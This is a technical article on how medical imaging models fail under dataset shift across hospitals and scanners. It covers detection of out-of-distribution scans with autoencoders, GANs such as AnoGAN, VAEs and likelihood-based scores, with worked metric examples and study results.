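# Detecting Dataset Shift and Irregular Scans in Medical Imaging with Generative Models and Energy Scores

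## How a change of hospital or scanner breaks a medical image model

Medical image models are programs, today nearly always neural networks, that take in a scan and return a diagnosis, a probability of disease or the outline of an organ. Developers train a model on some of the images that clinicians have labelled, hold out the rest, and report how well the model does on those. The held-out images normally come from the same hospitals as the training images, so the two sets share a distribution, meaning that they come from the same machines, working habits and kinds of patient. Images from that distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A good result on held-out images is weak evidence of how well the model will do on OOD images.

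Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. Staff can easily miss it because the model returns a probability for an unfamiliar image just as it does for a familiar one, often with as much confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch it. A second program scores each scan by how much it differs from the training images and flags the high scores. Some scores come from generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves, and others from the raw outputs of the diagnostic model.

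### The pneumonia study of 2018

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported that they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether radiology networks generalize to other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia, separately on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both combined. For pneumonia detection, they used the Indiana images only as an external test set.

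They measured performance by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a diagnostic model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen radiograph with pneumonia gets a higher output than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
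| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model performed worse at the other large hospital. Neither performed detectably worse in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 radiographs with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals there are so wide (0.644 to 0.807 for the NIH model) that a real drop could have gone undetected.

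The jointly trained model in the bottom row reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's radiographs were tested separately. The pooled score was higher because the model could tell the hospitals apart, not because it read lungs better. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of radiographs had one, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. Zech and colleagues showed that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, reaches 0.861 on the pooled set.

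To use that shortcut, a network must recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it named the source correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). One clue was the metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the field to mark left or right, which looks different from site to site. But the network did not need the token. It divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The team suspected that it also used small differences in acquisition, processing and file compression.

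Training at a single hospital does not protect a model from scanner differences. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable radiographs taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The team found the reason only when they looked through the images afterwards. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine weakly predicted disease.

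To test the explanation, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the split between hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana intervals overlap, so the size of the loss there is uncertain. The score on the training hospitals was clearly inflated, and would mislead a buyer who read only that figure.

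Some of the gap between the hospitals came from differences in labels and case mix. The text-mining program for Mount Sinai counted a report as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, and most Mount Sinai images were bedside films of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues could not say how much each factor contributed.

### Cross-site failures in newer models

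The problem persists in networks newer than those of 2018. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a newer design, a vision transformer, on the public NIH collection and tested both on radiographs from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The DenseNet ranked patients only slightly less well at Stanford than at NIH, with its average AUROC over eight shared findings falling from 0.857 to 0.824. But a clinic needs a yes or a no, so the developer fixes a cut-off, here on NIH data. At that cut-off, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, or about one case found out of 121. The transformer found no edema at all. For an enlarged heart, the DenseNet's sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Its AUROC for both findings stayed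 above 0.82, so it still tended to rank diseased patients above healthy ones, but nearly all its edema outputs had fallen below the cut-off.

In Hanoi the average AUROC over ten findings rose, from 0.829 to 0.893 for the DenseNet. Chapagai and colleagues attribute this to cleaner labels, since a panel of five radiologists had read the Vietnamese images, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Radiologists had also labelled the Stanford images, so that comparison also mixes the effect of new images with the effect of new labels, although a hospital installing the model would experience both changes together.

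The cut-off can also produce more false positives at a new site. *Finding Holes* describes a model that detects one growth pattern of prostate cancer. At outside laboratories, its sensitivity barely changed (0.92 internally, 0.90 externally), but its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly cleared, fell from 0.93 to 0.70. A model can also become worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones, which AUROC measures. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared four public X-ray collections. In the worst transfers, from the Spanish PadChest to two American datasets, AUROC fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

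### What changes from one hospital to the next

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts the causes into five types. X is the image, Y is the label and Z is the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. Two hospitals may differ in their patients, P(Z), in how the equipment turns anatomy into pixels, P(X|Z), in how common the disease is, P(Y), in how the disease appears in the body, P(Z|Y), or in how readers label the same image, P(Y|X). Real moves tend to combine several of these. In the paper's example, developers build a brain tumour model on 3-tesla magnetic resonance scans of mostly older patients, then deploy it on ordinary 1.5-tesla machines with younger patients, so image quality, brain size and the mix of tumours all change.

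*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a quality-control model that recognises how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from a Leica scanner at the home hospital, 81% on slides from another Leica model, 56% on slides from a Philips scanner and 50% on slides from a 3DHISTECH scanner. Each scanner was in a different hospital, so the laboratory changed along with the device.

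*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* came closer to isolating the scanner's effect by running slides from one hospital system through scanners from three manufacturers. AUROC barely changed (0.870, 0.877 and 0.884), but it fell to 0.772 on 95 slides from one outside hospital. A new scanner therefore does not harm every model's performance, and keeping the same scanner would not have guaranteed good performance at a new hospital.

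Pathologists dye tissue before examining it, and each laboratory's recipe differs slightly. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) measured how much these differences affect foundation models, large networks that turn a patch of tissue into a list of numbers on which others build diagnostic tools. For each patch, they took the 50 patches with the most similar numbers and divided the count showing the same type of cancer by the count from the same medical centre. A ratio above 1 means that the numbers reflect cancer type more than medical centre. Only one of the ten models had a ratio above 1, at 1.2.

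A simple classifier using the outputs of another model, Phikon-v2, could identify which of five centres an image came from with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest patches of the wrong type came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Colour correction has not solved this problem. In a later comparison of 20 models, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues combined colour correction with a statistical correction of the models' outputs, and accuracy still dropped between centres.

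**Patient mix.** The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a network by Harper and colleagues whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients, while sensitivity stayed at about 85%. The reviewers suspect that age-related anatomy or poorer scans caused the drop, but the study design cannot separate the two.

A model that has learned the prevalence of pneumonia at one hospital will be badly calibrated at another where the prevalence is very different, because the same image implies a different probability of disease. Suppose a shadow on a radiograph is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that shadow has about an 84% chance of pneumonia at the Mount Sinai rate of 34.2%, but about an 11% chance at the NIH rate of 1.2%.

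Tokens, inverted greys and printed text are harmless until they correlate with disease, when a network can use them as shortcuts. Some shortcuts work even at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to detect the tube, score well at many hospitals, and still miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived patient who has not yet been treated. An OOD detector may not help, since that patient's radiograph can look ordinary.

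### Covariate, prevalence and semantic shift

Covariate shift is a change in how images look while the diagnostic categories stay the same. In symbols, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a chest X-ray model may be trained on films taken with the beam entering at the patient's back, as is usual for patients who can stand, and then be given bedside films taken with the beam entering at the front. The heart and ribs look different in the bedside films, but the definition of pneumonia does not change.

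Prevalence shift is a change in how common each diagnosis is, as when a hospital moves a pneumonia model from an outpatient clinic to intensive care. Castro and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed, which in this example means that sick lungs look the same but are more common. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) instead hold P(Y|X) fixed in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. The two conditions are not interchangeable. In the shadow example, P(X|Y) was the same at both hospitals, but P(Y|X) fell from 84% to 11%.

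Semantic shift occurs when an image contains a disease or other content absent from the training data. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of a model that outlines COVID-19 lesions on chest CT and is then given a scan from a patient with fungal pneumonia. The model has no label for that disease, so it will mislabel whatever it outlines.

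Prevalence shift and covariate shift need different repairs. Rescaling the model's outputs can often fix prevalence shift, but it can make calibration much worse if the real cause was a new scanner. Covariate shift calls for harmonising the images or retraining the model, and harmonisation doesn't correct for a change in prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues have built a method that identifies the type of shift automatically from a batch of scans.

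### A shifted dataset and a single odd scan

All three definitions concern populations of images, whereas an irregular input is a single image the model was not built for. Examples include a side view sent to a frontal-view model, a corrupted file, a child's radiograph in an adult service, or an image showing an implant absent from the training data. Such an image may arrive when all the others are normal. Hong and colleagues class wrong views and implants as covariate shift, because the disease categories do not change, and use a separate term, contextual shift, for the wrong kind of scan or the wrong body part. For the person on duty, it is useful to know whether one image is wrong or the incoming images as a whole have changed.

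In a Dutch radiotherapy department, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) tracked the organ outlines that a network drew over six months and logged 93 isolated outliers, 16 sustained shifts and one slow drift (*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*). They monitored the outlines rather than the scans, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often an image detector would encounter each.

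A dataset can shift without containing any unusual images. If pneumonia rises from 1% to 34% of patients, each radiograph is still of a kind found in the training set, so the change is visible only across a batch and can't be detected by scoring images one at a time. In contrast, one sideways radiograph among 500 hardly changes a daily average, so detecting it requires scoring each image individually.

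### Score and threshold

Nearly every detector uses a function s that assigns each image x a score s(x), which is higher for images less like the training data. The detector flags x if s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. The methods differ in how they compute s.

Developers set the threshold τ using in-distribution images, since nobody can collect every kind of out-of-distribution image in advance. They can score a held-out set of normal scans and set τ so that 95% of the scores fall below it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the US Food and Drug Administration, took the mean score of the training images and flagged any image whose score was more than three standard deviations from it.

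Either procedure controls false alarms on normal scans, as long as normal scans don't change. With the 95% rule, a department that reads 200 scans a day should expect about ten false alarms on a day when every scan is normal. Because truly irregular scans are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Neither procedure guarantees how many OOD images the detector will catch, because that depends on images nobody had when they chose τ.

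The response to a flagged scan depends on the case. Hong and colleagues want the model to withhold its prediction and refer the scan to a human expert. They would reject a scan of the wrong type outright, because any output on it is meaningless. A scan that shows an unknown disease or comes from an unfamiliar scanner is more useful, because an expert can label it and developers can add it to the next round of training. When flags accumulate, or a whole day's batch crosses the threshold, the system needs investigating rather than the individual patient's scan. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* makes the hospital responsible for finding the root cause with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians before deciding whether to correct anything.

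A detector can flag an image as unusual even when the model diagnoses it correctly. The Hanoi radiographs came from other hospitals on another continent, yet the NIH-trained networks ranked them more accurately than NIH radiographs. Flagging all of them would have correctly signaled a change in distribution, but that change had not made the networks' ranking worse.

### AUROC and FPR95

To compare detectors, researchers score a mix of in-distribution and OOD images and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution image. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an expected AUROC of 50%.

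Suppose four normal images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD images score 3.5 and 5. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one normal and one OOD image. The OOD image at 5 scores higher than all four normal images, and the one at 3.5 scores higher than three of them. The OOD image therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, then measures the share of OOD images that it also accepts as normal. Lower is better. With four normal images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, which puts the threshold at 4. The detector then accepts the OOD image at 3.5 and rejects the one at 5, so FPR95 is 50%, a poor result even though the same six scores have a respectable AUROC.

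FPR stands for false positive rate, and papers differ on which class is positive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat in-distribution images as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD image that passes as normal, as in the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD images as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of normal images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. For the six scores, catching both OOD images requires a threshold just under 3.5, which also flags the normal image at 4. That is one of the four normal images, so FPR95 is 25%, compared with 50% under the other convention.

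Reversing both the labels and the direction of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but reversing only one changes an AUROC of 87.5% to 12.5%.

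## Learning normal images with autoencoders and GANs, 2017 to 2018

Normal scans are plentiful but labelled abnormal ones are scarce, so in 2017 and 2018 several groups trained networks to reproduce only normal scans. They expected such a network to copy healthy tissue well and a tumour badly, so that subtracting the copy from the original would leave the tumour visible. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, point out that training rewards good copies of normal regions but does not penalise good copies of abnormal ones, because the training scans contain no abnormalities.

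### The autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called the latent vector, and a decoder network, which turns z back into an image x̂ of the original size. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² over the normal images. For a new image, this difference is called the reconstruction error. The squared differences at each pixel form a map of where the reconstruction differs from the image, and their sum is a score for the whole image.

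Four neighbouring pixels might have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 in a healthy patient, and a lesion might raise the third to 0.9. If the autoencoder returns the healthy values, the squared error is 0.49 at the third pixel and zero elsewhere, as the developers intend. If it returns 0.9 for the third pixel, the error is zero everywhere and the method misses the lesion.

The latent vector is a bottleneck meant to prevent the autoencoder from copying its input. *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2017) explains that a hidden layer as wide as the input, with no further non-linearity, would learn to pass the input through. A narrower layer has to rely on regularities in the training images.

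### The variational autoencoder and the evidence lower bound

The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model, whereas a plain autoencoder strictly is not, because it produces an error but no probability. The VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors, q(z|x), usually a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each number in z. The decoder defines a distribution over images given a latent vector, p(x|z). The model also has a fixed prior over latent vectors, p(z), normally the standard normal distribution.

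The likelihood of an image is then p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, an average over every possible latent vector. This integral is intractable for a deep network, so training maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

Here E is the average over latent vectors drawn from q(z|x). The bound follows from multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the integral, which turns the integral into the average of p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) under q. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The bound is exact when q(z|x) equals the model's true posterior p(z|x).

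The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If p(x|z) is a normal distribution of fixed variance around the decoder's output, this term is the negative squared error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. For a single latent number with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. This penalty limits how much information z can carry about any one image, so it acts as a bottleneck even when z has many dimensions.

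A VAE detector can use either the reconstruction error or the negative ELBO as its score. The 2018 brain studies used the reconstruction error. That same year, likelihood-based scores failed in some cases because models assigned higher likelihoods to some images unlike the training data than to ordinary ones.

### AnoGAN and the search for the closest normal image

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, so healthy detail also shows up as error. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce sharper ones. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator G, which turns a random latent vector z into an image, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Training solves

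min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

so D improves at spotting generated images while G improves at fooling it. A GAN has no encoder, however, and so offers no direct way to find the latent vector that belongs to a given scan.

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, solved this with a search. Their detector, AnoGAN, starts from a random z, generates G(z) and compares it with the query image x. It then changes z slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the weights of both networks alone, and repeats this 500 times. The mismatch is

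L(z) = (1 − λ) Σ|x − G(z)| + λ Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

where f is the output of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The first sum compares pixels, and the second compares the features that the discriminator had learned. The team set λ to 0.1 on the basis of earlier experiments with photographs of faces. The value of L at the last step is the anomaly score. If x resembles the training images, the search should find a close match. If x contains something new, even the best G(z) should differ from it.

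Schlegl and colleagues trained AnoGAN on a million 64 × 64 pixel patches from 270 retinal scans without fluid. The scans were taken by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina. On 8,192 test patches, AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89 at detecting those with retinal fluid. An adversarial autoencoder of similar depth reached 0.73, and they noted that it tended to "over-adapt" to anomalous images. The discriminator's output for the query image alone gave 0.72. An earlier version of the second term, without the discriminator features, gave 0.88, so those features added little. The test patches came from scans of only 20 patients, ten healthy and ten diseased, so they are much weaker evidence than 8,192 independent samples would be.

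AnoGAN was hard to scale to larger images. Baur, Wiestler and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, trained it on whole brain slices of 256 × 256 pixels. The generated images looked realistic after about 82 passes through the data, but then training became unstable and they no longer resembled brains. AnoGAN was also slow. Even with only 100 search steps, it took nearly 20 seconds to process each slice, or more than six minutes for a patient with 20 slices. An autoencoder took about a hundredth of a second per slice.

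Later versions replaced the search with an encoder that supplies the latent vector directly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this approach in Efficient-GAN. f-AnoGAN, a 2019 successor by Schlegl's group, first trains the GAN on healthy images and then trains the encoder, according to *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024).

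### The brain MRI comparison by Chen and colleagues

In *Deep Generative Models in the Real-World*, Chen, Pawlowski and colleagues (2018) compared autoencoder-based detectors with each other and with older methods on public data. They trained on magnetic resonance scans from a Cambridge study of ageing, which covered 652 people aged 18 to 87 whom radiologists had confirmed as healthy. They tested on 285 patients with brain tumours, which are bright on the T2-weighted scans used, and on 220 stroke patients, whose lesions are dark on T1-weighted scans. They trained separate models for T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans.

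Besides the plain autoencoder and the VAE, they tried a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to remove added noise from images, and a Bayesian VAE, which also treats the network's weights as uncertain. The adversarial autoencoder uses a discriminator instead of the KL penalty to keep latent vectors close to the prior, and α-GAN adds a second discriminator that is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images.

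The first of three baselines subtracted the average healthy brain. The second, a Gaussian mixture model, described pixel brightness as a blend of tissue types whose proportions depend on location in the brain. The third was a U-Net, a supervised network trained on lesions that experts had outlined.

The AUROC below is calculated over individual pixels, lesion versus healthy, rather than whole images. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is perfect agreement.

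| Method | Tumour AUROC | Tumour Dice | Stroke AUROC | Stroke Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average healthy brain | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| VAE | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian VAE | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| α-GAN | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
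| Gaussian mixture | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| U-Net (supervised) | – | 0.80 | – | 0.50 |

The rows for the VAEs, the adversarial autoencoder and α-GAN are for images of 128 × 128 pixels. Doubling the resolution changed little.

The Gaussian mixture had a higher AUROC than every deep model on both tasks, and the plain autoencoder's AUROC on tumours was no better than that of subtracting an average brain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mixture had an advantage because its number of tissue types came from anatomical knowledge. The autoencoders' Dice scores on tumours were about twice the mixture's but only half the U-Net's, and they hardly worked on strokes.

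The two measures can differ this much because lesions fill so little of the image. Suppose lesions cover 200 of 10,000 pixels, and a threshold flags 160 of them along with 20% of the healthy pixels. Those rates are respectable for a ranking, but 20% of the healthy pixels is 1,960 false positives, so the Dice score is only 0.14.

Even the Dice scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Chen and colleagues tried about a thousand thresholds for each model and reported the best score, which requires labelled lesions that a hospital would not have. On the other hand, their healthy brains came from a different collection than the diseased ones, so some of the error probably reflected differences in scanning rather than disease. Baur and colleagues avoided that problem by taking all their scans on one Philips machine, and their best autoencoders reached Dice scores of about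 0.6 on multiple sclerosis lesions. But they also filtered out small errors afterwards and chose their threshold after looking at errors from both normal and abnormal scans, so the difference between the two studies' scores has several possible causes.

Chen and colleagues concluded that detecting abnormalities remained challenging for deep generative models. They noted that even if a model perfectly replaces a lesion with healthy-looking tissue, the two may differ only slightly in brightness, while a small mistake in copying a bright healthy structure can produce a larger error.

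### Too narrow and too wide

Baur and colleagues varied the bottleneck. With a latent vector of 512 numbers, the autoencoder failed to reproduce lesions, as intended, but it also lost the folds of the brain, so reconstruction errors appeared all over healthy tissue and Dice was 0.13. They then replaced the vector with a grid that preserves the layout of the image. An 8 × 8 grid with 64 numbers per cell raised Dice only to 0.20, and a 16 × 16 grid raised it to 0.59. The larger grid holds 16,384 numbers, a quarter of the number of pixels in the slice.

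Cai and colleagues found the opposite problem. They trained autoencoders on 64 × 64 pixel images and varied the latent vector's length from 128 down to 1. The first four columns of the table give the AUROC for whole images from two chest X-ray collections (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two brain MRI collections. The last column gives the best Dice score for outlining tumours in the BraTS scans.

| Latent length | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS | BraTS Dice |
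|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.327 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.327 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.392 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 | 0.408 |

Compressing each image to four numbers worked best for the X-rays, and with 128 the VinDr-CXR detector was no better than guessing. For the MRI collections, 16 or 32 worked best. Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety among healthy MRI slices, which come from different heights in the head.

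Cai and colleagues explain the pattern with information theory. An ideal latent vector would carry all the information needed to describe a normal image, H(Xₙ), and none of the extra information that describes a lesion. Ordinary training only ensures that the vector carries enough. Any spare capacity can also encode the lesion, so the vector's entropy should be reduced to match that of normal images. However, H(Xₙ) is unknown for real collections, and they chose the best vector length from the test results. They call this undesirable because a hospital without labelled abnormal scans could not do it. It also gave their tuned autoencoder an advantage over the VAE and two other methods, which all used a fixed length of 16. The VAE still outlined BraTS tumours better, with a Dice score of 0.471 against 0.392.

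Some earlier papers had blamed missed lesions on networks that learn to copy any input whatsoever. Cai and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the latent vector is less than half as long as the layer that feeds it. A narrow bottleneck does not rule out copying particular abnormal images, though, as Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show with a simple case. A well-trained linear autoencoder, one without non-linear steps, projects each input onto a flat surface fitted to the training data. Let the columns of V be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface. The reconstruction of a is aVVᵀ. Any point on the surface has the form a = cVᵀ, and since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

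aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero however large c is. If the normal data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder reproduces (100, 100) perfectly. The much closer point (1, 0) comes back as (0.5, 0.5) and looks more abnormal.

Networks with ReLU units, the most common non-linear kind, can behave in the same way outside the training data. Each unit is either off or linear, and far enough from the data the units stop switching, so the whole network becomes linear. Bouman and Heskes also tested an image autoencoder with a latent vector of two numbers, trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They searched the latent space and found an image that resembled none of those digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

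Bouman and Heskes had to search for that image, so the experiment shows that such blind spots exist but doesn't show that hospitals would often encounter them. The blind spots also varied with the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. A detector may therefore pass its tests and still have blind spots. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained autoencoder for such images before relying on it. With later diffusion models, the bottleneck could be adjusted after training by changing the amount of noise added to the image.

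### Locating a lesion and rejecting a scan

Chen et al. and Baur et al. measured how well a detector marks abnormal pixels. A detector that screens scans for a diagnostic model has to accept or reject each scan as a whole, and good performance at one task does not imply good performance at the other.

A slice of 65,536 pixels with an average error of 0.01 per pixel has a total error of about 655. A lesion of 100 pixels with an error of 0.5 each adds about 49 to that total. A new scanner that raises the average error from 0.010 to 0.012 adds about 131, even though no single pixel stands out. A summed score would therefore increase more for the scanner than for the lesion, although an error map would show the lesion clearly.

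The tasks also need different training images. To find lesions, developers train only on images of healthy people. A detector that screens images for a pneumonia model should instead be trained on every kind of image the model was built for, including images of patients with pneumonia. If it were trained only on healthy lungs, it would flag the patients the model is supposed to diagnose.

*Chester* (2019) presents a chest X-ray program that runs in a web browser and includes an early example of outlier detection for whole images. Its developers compared several scores from an autoencoder trained with a GAN. The distance of the latent vector from its expected centre missed most outliers. Squared error could not separate chest X-rays in an outside pneumonia collection from small photographs of everyday objects, but SSIM, which compares local structure, could. The outside X-rays still tended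 to be classed as outliers, and the developers could not tell whether the detector was wrong or the images really differed from the training data.

### Lateral and frontal chest X-rays, 2025

In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (2025), Karimi, Farnia and Bae used AnoGAN's search to screen whole images. They trained a GAN on frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of over 370,000 images, and treated side views as OOD. For each new image, the program adjusts z to bring G(z) closer to it. Once the distance falls to a set threshold, the program applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of values in the generated and real images. It flags the image if the p-value is below 0.05. This cut-off does not guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, because the test assumes that the values are independent,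 and neighbouring pixels are not.

Karimi and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy, 100% precision and 95% recall at the best of five settings. Every flagged image was a side view, but one side view in twenty was missed. In their conclusion, they report 100% detection, which matches the precision but not the recall. The other four settings gave accuracies from 82.5% to 94%. When frontal images were treated as OOD instead, the best accuracy was 92.5%.

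The paper does not give the size of the test set, so readers cannot work out how precise these figures are. If there were only 20 side views, catching 19 of them would give a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 75% to almost 100%. The paper also does not describe a separate validation set for choosing the setting, so 97.5% is probably optimistic for new images.

Telling frontal from lateral chest views is easy by the standards of this field, although Karimi and colleagues consider it harder than recognising a different organ because both views show the same chest. A frontal view shows the lungs side by side, while a lateral view superimposes them. Simple edge detection, which involves no learning about anatomy, was right 83% of the time, and a comparison of brightness histograms was right 73.5% of the time. Zech and colleagues' network, trained on labelled examples to recognise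 hospitals, made a much finer distinction. Developers know in advance that side views will turn up, so they could train a classifier on labelled examples of both views. A GAN would be more useful for unanticipated faults, but the study tested no irregular inputs other than the wrong view, and only in adults.

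## The finding that likelihood can rank foreign images as more normal, 2018

Flagging images to which a model assigns a low probability density seems to be a more direct test than reconstruction error. Christopher Bishop proposed this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). A classifier has had few training examples to learn from in low-density regions, so the system should refuse to answer there.

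The rule can work well on small inputs. In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, Raya (2020) trained a VAE on artificial data with 16 numbers per example and used its likelihood to detect points from a distant cluster, with an AUROC of 0.9999. In a similar test with 784 numbers per example, the size of a 28 × 28 image, the AUROC fell to 0.68, even though the centre of the distant cluster was farther away than in the first test.

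### Normalizing flows and the change of variables

A VAE gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, whereas a normalizing flow gives the exact value. A flow is a network f that converts an image x into a latent vector z = f(x) with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Every step is smooth and reversible, so no two images share a latent vector. Developers choose a simple density p_z for the latent vectors, usually the standard normal distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

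log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The first term on the right is the log density of the latent vector. In the second term, ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian matrix, whose entries are the rates at which each latent number changes with each pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x.

Suppose x is a number spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and z = f(x) = 2x. Then z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. Since f doubles lengths, x has density 1 × 2 = 2, and multiplying this by the interval's length of 0.5 gives a total probability of 1. A density can therefore exceed 1, and it gives a probability only when integrated over a volume.

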